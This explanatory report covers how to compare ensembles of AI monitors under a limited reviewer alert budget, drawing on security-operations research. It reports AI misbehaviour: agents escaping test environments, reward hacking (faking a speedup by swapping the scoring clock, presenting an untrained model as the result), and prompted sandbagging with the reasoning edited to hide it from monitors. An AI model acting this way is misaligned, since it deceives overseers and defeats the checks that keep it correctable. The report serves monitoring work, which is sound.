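# Comparing ensembles of AI monitors under a fixed alert budget

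## Monitors, alerts and the alert budget

An AI monitor is an automatic detector that scores or judges what an AI system does, so that a person or another program can step in when something is wrong. Developers run monitors on chatbots, to catch users who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. They often run more than one monitor, and two or more whose outputs feed a single decision about which cases to flag are called an ensemble. An ensemble usually catches more bad behaviour than any of its members does alone, but it usually also flags more cases for people to check. A single monitor set to flag that many cases would also have caught more. A fair evaluation therefore has to separate the benefit of combining monitors from the benefit of flagging more cases. This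 requires a few measures that security engineers have used, and sometimes confused, for decades.

### What monitors read, and what follows a flag

A text classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that score each reply together with its prompt. An activation probe is a far smaller model, sometimes a single linear formula, that scores a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. The monitored model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. A rule is a fixed test written by hand, such as a pattern that matches any public web address. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether a case is bad. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*,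 Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes and judges to detect prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as judges built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

A "case" is the unit a monitor assesses, which may be one command, one exchange with a user, or a whole session of an agent's work. Classifiers and probes give each case a score, and the monitor flags cases that score above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold can add flags, on good and bad cases alike, but never removes any. Rules and judges often return only a yes or no, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

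The response to a flag depends on when the monitor runs. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect, such as the judge in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reviews a coding agent's riskier commands. If the judge flags a command, the software blocks it and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), most of the permission rules that users have set still apply before the judge sees a command, except for those so broad that they would let an agent run almost anything. Anthropic introduced a harsher response after Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that watches the company's test environments for escape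 attempts. A flag from this classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Other monitors work offline, on records of what an agent has already done. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement at AI companies, in which monitors read transcripts and flag suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge whether it is concerning and choose a response. Software may also filter the flags before reviewers see them. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two language-model judges that each flag about 1% of the internal traffic they monitor. A second stage discards 95% of the flags from one of the judges, and researchers read around 50 agent transcripts a week from the whole pipeline.

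In this report, an alert is a case flagged for review. A case that several monitors flag counts as one alert because a reviewer has to open it only once. The alert budget is the number or share of cases that reviewers can examine in a given period.

### Five measures and two identities

In an invented example, a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day. The agent does something bad in 100 of them, and the other 9,900 are harmless. Reviewers can examine 200 sessions a day. Monitor A scores every session, and the company sets the threshold to flag the 200 with the highest scores. Of those, 60 are bad and 140 are harmless.

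| Measure | Definition | Monitor A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | bad cases ÷ all cases | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |
| Catch rate | bad cases flagged ÷ all bad cases | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases | 140 ÷ 9,900 = 1.4% |
| Flag rate | alerts ÷ all cases | 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2% |
| Precision | bad cases flagged ÷ alerts | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |

The base rate is a property of the company's traffic and doesn't depend on the monitor. The flag rate is the only measure in the table that a developer can measure on live traffic without knowing which sessions were bad. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their finished system, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. When bad cases are very rare, nearly all flags fall on harmless ones, so the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. Monitor A's flag rate (2%)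 is further above its false positive rate (1.4%) because almost a third of its alerts are real.

Other writers call the catch rate recall, sensitivity, detection rate or true positive rate, and call the share of bad cases missed the false negative rate. These synonyms are harmless, but "false alarm rate" is more of a problem because its meaning varies. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found security papers that used it for the share of harmless cases flagged, others that used it for the share of alerts that are false, and others whose formula gives the share of attacks missed. For monitor A, these three rates are 1.4%, 70% and 40%. Erbacher also found a review that compared such figures as though they measured the same thing. Anyone comparing published monitors therefore needs to check how each rate was calculated.

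Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor sorts correctly, is best left out. Monitor A sorts 9,820 of the 10,000 sessions correctly, or 98.2%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99%. Erbacher also objects to accuracy because it gives full credit for the large number of harmless cases that nobody needed help with.

Two identities tie the five measures together. Every alert is either a bad case or a harmless one, so the flag rate is the sum of two shares:

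flag rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For monitor A this gives 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.0141, which is 0.006 + 0.014, or 2%. Precision is the part of that sum that comes from bad cases:

precision = base rate × catch rate ÷ flag rate

Here that is 0.006 ÷ 0.02, or 30%. If two monitors run on the same cases and raise the same number of alerts, they have the same base rate and flag rate, so by the second identity their precision is the catch rate times a shared constant. (At this company the constant is one half, so even a perfect monitor that used all 200 alerts would reach a precision of only 50%.) The monitor that catches more therefore also has the higher precision and the lower false positive rate, and all three measures rank the two monitors the same way. If the monitors raise different numbers of alerts, the rankings can differ.

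### Why most alerts are false when bad cases are rare

A false positive rate of 1.4% sounds small, yet 70% of monitor A's alerts are false. The reason is that the 1.4% applies to 9,900 sessions and the 60% to only 100. The classic treatment comes from computer security: Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small network of a few dozen machines that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Suppose a detector catches both and has a false positive rate of one in a thousand. It then raises about 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real ones, and its precision is

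0.00002 × 1 ÷ (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Now cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. The detector raises one false alarm a day, and precision climbs to 66%. If this improved detector caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would slip to 58%, a modest loss by comparison. With so few bad cases, the false positive rate governs precision almost by itself.

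Axelsson had to invent his traffic figures, but later measurements also suggest that real attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study of one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a true attack, though other sites may do better. Bad cases can be just as rare in the records of AI agents. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access while looking for further break-ins by its models. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for Claude to review, and the search turned up the four incidents the company already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The low yield is not a flaw in the scan, because Anthropic had deliberately made it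 broad and it looked for internet access rather than harm. The invented company's base rate of 1% is high by comparison, and its main advantage is that it keeps the counts large enough to follow.

Precision therefore does not carry over from one set of cases to another. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. If its catch rate and false positive rate stayed the same, Monitor A would have a precision of 97% on such a set, compared with 30% on the company's real traffic.

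### Combining two monitors

Two simple rules can combine two monitors into one decision. The OR rule flags a case if either monitor flags it, and the AND rule flags it only if both do.

If each monitor keeps the threshold it had on its own, the OR rule flags every case that at least one member flags. Its alerts therefore include every member's catches and false positives, so it must catch at least as many cases as the member that catches the most, and raise at least as many alerts as the member that raises the most. The AND rule flags only the cases that every member flags, so its catches and alerts cannot outnumber those of any member. Precision can rise or fall under either rule.

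This is true even if the second monitor is no good. Under the OR rule, adding a monitor that flagged sessions at random would still leave the catch rate at or above monitor A's. An OR ensemble at unchanged thresholds always catches at least as many bad cases as its best member, so a developer who reports this result could have known it without running the test.

The judge in Claude Code is an example of the AND rule, although Anthropic describes it as two stages. A fast check looks at each command, a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the fast one flagged, and the software blocks a command only if both flag it. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the fast check alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and requiring both lowered it to 0.4%. But requiring both also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions where the agent had overstepped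 what its user wanted. The size of that increase is uncertain because the set is small, but misses also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The invented company also has a second monitor, B. Like A, it flags the 200 sessions it scores highest. Of B's flagged sessions, 50 are bad. Among the sessions that both monitors flag, 35 are bad and 20 are harmless.

| | Bad sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts | Catch rate | Precision |
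|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 60 | 140 | 200 | 60% | 30% |
| Monitor B | 50 | 150 | 200 | 50% | 25% |
| A AND B | 35 | 20 | 55 | 35% | 64% |
| A OR B | 75 | 270 | 345 | 75% | 22% |

The OR row adds the two monitors' counts and subtracts the sessions both flagged, so that no session counts twice: 60 + 50 − 35 = 75 bad sessions and 140 + 150 − 20 = 270 harmless ones. A is better than B, since both raise 200 alerts and A has the higher catch rate and precision. Moving from A to the OR rule raises the catch rate from 60% to 75% but lowers precision from 30% to 22%. The AND rule has by far the best precision in the table and the worst catch rate, but it uses only 55 of the 200 alerts that reviewers can check, and it would catch more with looser thresholds.

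The ensemble caught 75 bad sessions, a quarter more than the 60 that monitor A, the better of the two, caught alone. But it also raised 345 alerts, compared with A's 200. The 145 extra alerts were sessions that B flagged and A did not, and 130 of them were harmless. Reviewers with time for 200 sessions cannot read 345, so the company would have to hire more reviewers to get all 75 catches. If it did hire, it could instead lower A's threshold until A also raised 345 alerts, which would very likely catch some of the 40 bad sessions that A had missed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the rise from 60 to 75 comes from the 145 extra alerts.

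## Setting the budget from what reviewers can handle

The number of alerts a company can review in a day depends on how many reviewers it has, how many hours each of them spends on alerts, and how long an alert takes:

alerts per day = reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ average minutes per alert

The invented company has ten reviewers. They work eight-hour days but spend only six of those hours on alerts, because handovers, reports and meetings take up the rest, so together they have 3,600 minutes. A reviewer needs about six minutes to read through a flagged session and decide whether anything looks wrong. At that pace the team could get through 600 sessions a day, but some alerts take far longer. Monitor A's 200 alerts include 60 bad sessions, and each of those takes another 40 minutes while the reviewer works out what the agent did and what needs repairing. The longer investigation applies to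 30% of alerts, so the average is

6 + 0.30 × 40 = 18 minutes

and 3,600 ÷ 18 gives 200 alerts a day. A manager who had timed only the first reading would have set the budget three times too high.

The average review time per alert also depends on the monitor. Monitor B's 200 alerts include 50 bad sessions and would take 3,200 minutes. If the company ran both monitors under the OR rule at their old thresholds, the 345 alerts, 75 of them bad, would take 5,070 minutes, slightly more time than fourteen reviewers have. If the company set its budget in minutes instead, a monitor that caught more bad sessions would have fewer of its alerts reviewed, which would penalize it for catching them. Setting the budget in alerts avoids this, but reviewers run over their time on days when the monitor catches more bad sessions.

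Published review times are a poor substitute for timing one's own reviewers, because "reviewing an alert" covers such different jobs. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), volunteers took 16 to 21 seconds per alert, but each alert was a small table and they only had to decide whether to pass it on. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), security analysts took about two minutes to sort each suspicious email. (The paper's table gives the unit as seconds, but two seconds is too short to check an email and its attachments.) Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports an average of 75 minutes for a full investigation, based on a survey of security staff. None of these figures is a good estimate of how long it takes to review the transcript of an agent that has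 been working for hours.

### When more alerts arrive than reviewers can open

The best evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million alerts that one network monitor raised over four years at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. (This is the field study behind the 0.01% figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite.) Until August 2020 the monitor raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day. The centre's security team then introduced software that automatically blocks the most obvious attackers. From December 2020 the average was about 25,000 alerts a day, of which the software handled 45%, leaving nearly 13,800 for people. If all nine members of the team had worked eight hours every day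 on nothing else, they could have given each alert 19 seconds. Their actual load was heavier, because the data exclude alerts from the centre's other tools.

The harm from this overload is harder to determine. Eleven attackers got in during the period, and the network monitor led staff to seven of them. It raised no relevant alert for the other four, which the team heard about from users and other sources, so analysts did not overlook a warning in those cases. But the list contains only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. It would omit any attack whose alert analysts skipped and that nobody found another way. Yang and colleagues could not explain 24% of the alerts from the later period, and some of those could have come from such attacks.

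Delay is easier to see. One night in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server at about 03:42. The monitor raised its first alert at 03:44 and about 1,100 more over the next three and a half hours, as the attacker used the server to probe other machines. An analyst noticed at 07:11 and cut the server off. Across twenty years of incident reports from the same centre, more attacks began outside working hours than within them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. A daily budget hides such delays. If a company's agents run all night and its monitors are meant to interrupt them, the company needs a separate budget for each shift.

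Alerts also arrive unevenly. The Illinois centre's daily alert counts jumped when attackers began scanning widely for a newly published flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library. A team staffed for the average day carries a backlog from such days into the next, so it needs either spare capacity or a rule for which alerts to drop.

Surveys suggest that many teams leave alerts unread. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring centre"), cites a survey of 1,450 security specialists whose organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unprocessed. In a survey of 250 people reported by Expert Insights, the share was nearly a third. Companies that sell security tools paid for both surveys, and the respondents were estimating, which may be why the two figures are so far apart. The capacity formula still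 makes it believable that many alerts go unread. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations in the smaller survey received more than 50 alerts a day. At 75 minutes each, 50 alerts take 62.5 hours to review, while ten people working six hours a day can provide only 60.

An attack can succeed even after a tool detects it if staff don't read or believe the alert. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool, but this is a guess.

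### Alerts that are correct but harmless

The 99% in that paper's title is one interviewee's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false positives, but those who gave numbers differed widely. One found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

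The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two different things. A false alarm is an alert with no security event behind it. A "benign trigger" is an alert that correctly detects what the rule was written to find, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule may flag computers that run an outdated version of Java. That version is vulnerable, but the company needs it for an old system and has accepted the risk. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the interviewee's 99% were mostly benign triggers.

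Yang and colleagues quantified the distinction for the later part of their data. At least 49% of alerts were benign triggers, including 2.7 million set off by outside firms testing the centre's defences with its agreement. Another 27% came from real attacks that failed, and 0.01% from attacks that succeeded. Nobody could explain the remaining 24%.

A harmless session counts against the budget whether it is a false alarm or a benign trigger, because a reviewer has to open it either way, and the false positive rate includes both. A more accurate detector raises fewer false alarms, but it will keep raising benign triggers, since it already detects what its designers wanted. Removing benign triggers requires giving the monitor more context or a narrower target. For example, a monitor might flag an agent for deleting a folder of files that the user had asked it to delete. The deletion is real,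 but reviewing the alert wastes time. A monitor that also reads the user's instructions could recognize that the user requested the deletion. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts for signs of internet access probably produced millions of benign triggers.

Failed attacks are awkward to classify. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafts verdicts for analysts in a working security centre. The assistant and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst had closed the ticket as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear mistake by the assistant. In some of the others, the analysts closed the ticket because the suspicious traffic had been dropped before it could do anything. A developer of AI agents would probably agree with the assistant, because an agent that tries to escape its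 test environment and fails has still done something the developer needs to know about. Whichever rule a company chooses, it has to apply the same one to every monitor it compares, or their precision figures will not be comparable.

### Does a queue full of false alarms make reviewers worse?

Reviewers can run out of time, but they may also become tired or cynical when most alerts are false alarms, and start to misjudge the ones they do open. If so, a company should set its budget below the number of alerts reviewers have time for.

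For *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) built an open-source web application that imitates an analyst's screen, with 73 alerts about "impossible travel". In a typical alert, one account logs in from Seattle and then from Moscow less than two hours later. Someone may have stolen the password, or the user may have a VPN that disguises their location. The participant sees a few facts about the logins, can consult a short guide, and decides whether to escalate the alert to a senior analyst.

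Layman and Roden then used the application in an experiment with 52 volunteers, most of them from computing courses and mailing lists at a university in North Carolina. They discarded one person's answers. Each volunteer judged 50 alerts, of which 50% were false alarms in one group and 86% in the other.

| | 50% group | 86% group |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
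| Median precision of escalations | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |

Layman and Roden summarise this as the 86% group having 47% lower precision and working 40% slower than the 50% group, with no significant difference in sensitivity, the share of true alarms that participants escalated. The 47% is in percentage points. The 50% group's precision was 80%, so the 86% group's was 59% lower in relative terms.

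That sounds like a collapse in judgement, but precision would have fallen anyway, because true alarms were rarer in the 86% group's queue. The averages in the table make it possible to check how much of the fall this explains. People in the 50% group escalated 78% of true alarms and got 75% of all decisions right, which implies that they also escalated about 28% of the false alarms. With exactly the same skill, they would have escalated 0.78 × 7 ≈ 5.5 of the true alarms in the 86% group's queue and 0.28 × 43 ≈ 12 of the false ones. Their precision would have been

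5.5 ÷ (5.5 + 12) ≈ 0.31

or 31%, which is close to the 33% that the 86% group managed. The same sum for the 86% group shows that its members escalated about 23% of their false alarms. They were no worse at dismissing false alarms than the 50% group, and perhaps slightly better. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a bad queue made anyone less able to tell true alarms from false ones. Both groups also reported about the same workload, frustration and confidence.

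The 86% group did escalate a smaller share of both kinds of alarm on average, as one would expect if people who rarely see a real attack become more inclined to say no. Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* reports such a shift, called a "no threat" bias, and notes that it appears in laboratories but that few people have studied it in real workplaces. Layman and Roden's data offer at most a hint of it, because the difference in escalating true alarms could be due to chance and the medians go the other way. Layman and Roden contrast their result with a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in which people did get worse at spotting malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless, a proportion that many real queues match or exceed.

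The average alert took the 86% group 37% longer to check. The group may have been slower because it had seen so few true alarms to compare with, or false alarms may take longer to dismiss. The extra time reduces the budget whatever the cause. If the invented company's six-minute first reading also took 37% longer, its budget would drop from 200 alerts a day to 178. A company should therefore time its reviewers on a queue with about the precision it expects in practice, rather than on a training set where half the cases are bad.

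None of these experiments varied the number of alerts between groups while keeping the mix the same, so they can't show how many alerts it takes for judgement to fail. Layman and Roden's participants all finished within an hour, so the experiment was unlikely to detect the fatigue of a long shift. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the false positive rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in reviewers' accuracy since the start of the shift. Fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds a tolerance, which each site chooses for itself. Only a few of the 87 core studies in their survey tested anything in a working centre.

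The evidence that reviewers have limited capacity is therefore strong, and any company can calculate its own limit. There is no good evidence for a particular number of alerts a day beyond which reviewers' judgement fails, so a company that wants such a number has to look for it in its own queue. It could slip in sessions whose correct verdict it already knows, at different hours and on light and heavy days, and record what share of the bad ones reviewers catch. If that share drops late in the shift, the budget of 200 alerts is too high, even though reviewers have time to open them all.

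### Silencing noisy rules

A team that cannot keep up can instead reduce the number of alerts its detection rules raise. In the survey that Expert Insights reports, two in five respondents had switched off a rule, or thought about doing so, because it raised more alerts than they could handle. A less drastic step is to add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore one harmless pattern. For example, one rule raises an alert when somebody deletes important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. Microsoft's antivirus program deletes and recreates its tasks whenever it upgrades, so every upgrade set off the rule until a maintainer excluded deletions by machine accounts.

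Each exclusion of this kind is sensible when somebody adds it, but most stay in place for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only ones covering some method of attack, so maintainers do not seem to revisit the riskiest exclusions first.

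Their explanation is that people review a rule when it fires too often, but an exclusion stops it from firing, so nothing prompts anyone to ask whether the exclusion is still needed. Of the exclusions that name a file or folder, 64% would also cover any program with the right filename, so an attacker could exploit them without special access to the computer.

The people in the study maintain a public collection, respond to complaints from many organisations and have no queue of their own, so a working security team might behave differently. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also identified exclusions with an automatic test, and when one of them checked a sample by hand, about 17% of the supposed additions turned out to be something else. That is far too few to overturn a ratio of more than five to one.

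An exclusion works much like a stricter threshold in that it reduces the number of alerts but may also hide bad sessions. A comparison should therefore run each monitor with the exclusions it will have in use. Otherwise, the monitor's results will include any catches and false alarms that those exclusions would have kept from reviewers.

### Reading from the top of a ranked list

Ranking alerts deals with overload without switching anything off. Reviewers start with the alert most likely to be real and work down until their time runs out, so the budget determines how far they get. Many security teams already rank alerts by severity, using the level each rule's author assigned to it. Risk-based alerting, which the software company Splunk and its users popularized, also considers other events around the same time. A program crash, a new user account and a large upload may each mean little,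 but all three on one machine in one day look like a break-in.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the idea on eight sets of labelled alerts. They scored each alert on the severity of its rule, how many other alerts the same machine had raised, how varied those alerts were, how rare the alert was and how irregular its timing was. They combined these scores in a weighted average, tuning the weights for each set on the other seven. They measured each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 50% for a random order. The combined score averaged 92%, compared with 72% for severity alone and 87% for the variety of alerts, the best single signal.

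They also calculated the results for a team that can read only a tenth of its alerts. In one set, with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of the true alerts, while the top tenth by severity contained about 29. In another set, with 51 true alerts and 1,768 false ones, the figures were 50 and about 8. Even with the combined ranking, more than 95% of the roughly 920 alerts that analysts would read in the first set would be false.

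The method did best on those two sets. On the weakest of the eight, the combined score reached only 73%. Uetz and colleagues also let each score depend on alerts that came shortly afterwards as well as before, which means waiting half an hour or more before ranking anything. When they used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92% to 75%, barely better than ranking by severity. Seven of the eight sets come from test networks with simulated users, and no analyst took part in the study. Uetz and colleagues assumed that every alert takes equally long to review, and they leave it to future studies with real analysts to test whether a better ranking reduces fatigue. They do show that a team's catch rate depends heavily on the order in which it reads alerts, so anyone who compares two monitors under a budget should check that both had an equally good ranking.

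### Handing the first look to an AI

Some teams now let an AI system read alerts before people do. Antipov's article claims that analysts who had heard from an AI that something was safe missed three times as many attacks as analysts without the AI. The claim probably comes from Bono's trial, whose figures match. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious.

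The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without help. The second saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious listed first. The third saw the emails in the same order but without verdicts. The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted one in each analyst's list by giving a malicious email a false verdict of "not malicious" and a plausible reason. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without help.

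The effect is large and unlikely to be chance, but "three times as many attacks" is misleading because the ratio applies only to emails that the AI got wrong. Analysts with the AI were slightly better at confirming the malicious emails that it got right, by 88% to 82%, though that difference could be chance. If the AI recognises four out of five malicious emails, about what Microsoft measures, the two effects nearly cancel and analysts catch around 80% overall with or without it. Each analyst also saw only one planted email that the AI got wrong, so the 46% and 17% figures are each based on about fifty answers. The analysts with the AI also saw their emails in a different order, so the AI's verdicts may not account for the whole difference.

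The trial also found little sign that analysts accept the AI's verdicts uncritically. When the AI wrongly called a harmless email malicious, analysts agreed 54% of the time, but analysts without the AI made the same mistake 48% of the time. The AI mostly influenced analysts toward dismissing emails, which is the more dangerous direction for a monitor.

Bono concludes that analysts should not read the emails the AI clears, since they tend to agree with it anyway, and the product already closes those emails automatically. Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the AI made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many in a less favourable case where it was right about four times in five and more of the emails were malicious. Most of the gain came from having fewer emails to read. But nobody can correct the AI once it closes an email. With an AI that recognises four out of five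 malicious emails, the average catch rate was 70% when analysts skipped the emails it cleared, compared with 79% for analysts on their own. After Bono adjusted for experience, the gap shrank to four points, which could be due to chance.

A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found a steeper trade-off. It used a language model's verdicts on 73 attacks over two days to compare three ways of responding. When a person reviewed every alert, the team had 76 reviews a day and contained 32 attacks, typically after 29 minutes. When the model acted alone on any verdict it was at least 80% confident in, people had only 6 reviews a day and the typical time fell to 9 minutes, but the system contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model had closed alerts about real ones. The model also took about two actions a day against harmless activity, such as cutting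 off an engineer during an incident. With a 95% threshold, it still took 1.3 such actions a day.

Better models may narrow this gap, but evidence that they have done so reliably is still thin. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) argues that automated triage does not yet keep both missed attacks and needless escalations low, and introduces a test in which an AI agent must search a live system for evidence about each alert. The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* reports that analysts using one company's AI tool were faster, more accurate and more resistant to fatigue, but the study used two alerts, which is too few to test fatigue.

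When comparing monitors, a company can treat an AI that closes alerts before people see them as another monitor, joined to the others by the AND rule, so a session reaches a reviewer only if a detector flags it and the AI leaves the alert open. Closing alerts leaves room in the budget to loosen the detectors' thresholds, but every bad session the AI closes is a miss. The company should therefore count both alerts and catches after the AI has closed alerts. If it counted only the alerts at that point and the catches earlier, the ensemble would appear to fit the budget while being credited with bad sessions that no reviewer saw.

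## Assembling test cases and labels

Counting catches and false alarms requires knowing which sessions were bad. The invented example assumes 100 bad sessions a day, but a real company has to find out which of its sessions are bad. Its test set needs every kind of bad session the company worries about, because a monitor that recognises cheating on a test may miss data theft. The harmless sessions should come from the company's real traffic. Benign triggers depend on what its users usually ask agents to do, so tidy examples written for the test would make every monitor's false positive rate look too low.

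The company then has to divide the sessions into one set for choosing thresholds and another for scoring. A threshold chosen on one set of sessions also fits the chance features of that set, so the monitor will do worse on new sessions. Scoring on the set used to choose thresholds would favour ensembles in particular, because they have more thresholds to adjust.

### Natural, prompted and injected failures

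The most convincing bad sessions come from agents that misbehaved without being asked to, but these are hard to find. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 natural cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets around the constraints of its task instead of solving it. In one, an agent told to make a training script run faster presented the original, untrained model as the result.

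METR's staff found these runs by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using some automated classification. A person then checked each one. The labels are therefore good, but the selection is biased, because a hack that produced an ordinary score and used none of the searched words was less likely to be included. A monitor that relies on the same signs will look better on MALT than it would elsewhere. The 103 runs make up 0.9% of the dataset, and METR warns against treating that figure as a base rate.

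METR found few natural cases of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can, and none of the most severe kinds. So it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag or sabotage its tasks without getting caught, and MALT contains 1,505 prompted runs. The model often mentioned its instructions in its written reasoning, which would have made the bad runs trivial to catch, so METR had a second model edit those mentions out. The same editor also processed the reasoning from ordinary runs, so that monitors couldn't identify the bad runs by signs of editing. Catch rates on prompted runs may still be too high, because METR considers many of these runs obvious and expects that a model could hide its intentions better.

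Researchers can also inject a failure by writing it into the transcript of an ordinary session, as Apollo Research, another evaluator of AI models, has done. This lets researchers know exactly where the failure is and make as many of each kind as they need. But the rest of the transcript comes from an agent that did nothing wrong, and a monitor may detect the mismatch more easily than the failure.

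A comparison should report natural, prompted and injected cases separately. If a second monitor catches additional cases only among the prompted ones, it may be detecting signs of the prompting.

### How wrong labels use up a small budget

MALT also has 1,014 harmless runs that people reviewed and 8,229 that METR presumes harmless. METR estimates that 6% of the presumed-harmless labels are wrong, which would mean that about 494 of those runs contain behaviour that should have been labelled.

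An error rate of 6% may sound tolerable, but a budget of 2% would allow only 165 alerts on those 8,229 runs, and a budget of 1% only 82. The mislabelled runs alone could fill either budget several times over. Suppose someone tests a perfect monitor on the presumed-harmless runs together with the 103 natural reward hacks, 8,332 runs in all, with a budget of 2%, or 167 alerts. The monitor ranks all 597 truly bad runs above the rest but has no reason to put the 103 labelled ones first. If it picks 167 of the 597 at random, it will flag about

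167 × 103 ÷ 597 ≈ 29

labelled hacks. Its measured catch rate would be 28% and its measured precision 17%, although every alert was correct. With a budget of 1%, the measured catch rate would be 14%. A worse monitor that happened to recognise only the obvious, labelled hacks would beat it easily. (Some of the mislabelled runs may contain only mild misbehaviour, which a monitor could reasonably rank lower.)

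The same problem arises if a company labels all of a day's traffic harmless because 99% of it is. Monitor A's 60 catches would then count as false alarms, and its false positive rate would appear to be 2% instead of 1.4%.

METR avoids labeling errors by scoring monitors only on runs that people have reviewed. But with 1,014 harmless runs, a false positive rate of 1% means ten runs, so a few unusual ones could shift the threshold a lot. A company with a small budget may do better to use the larger set and have someone read every supposedly harmless run that any of the competing monitors flags. At a budget of 2%, this means reading at most 165 runs per monitor, and it corrects every error that affects the alerts. Bad runs that no monitor flags stay mislabeled, which inflates every catch rate by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking of the monitors.

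### Catch rates at a 5% false positive rate

METR set its own limit based on reviewers' capacity, estimating that its researchers could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best language-model judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. In one surprising miss, an agent asked to speed up a program replaced the clock that the scoring script would read with one that ran a thousand times slower. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and praised its valid optimisations.

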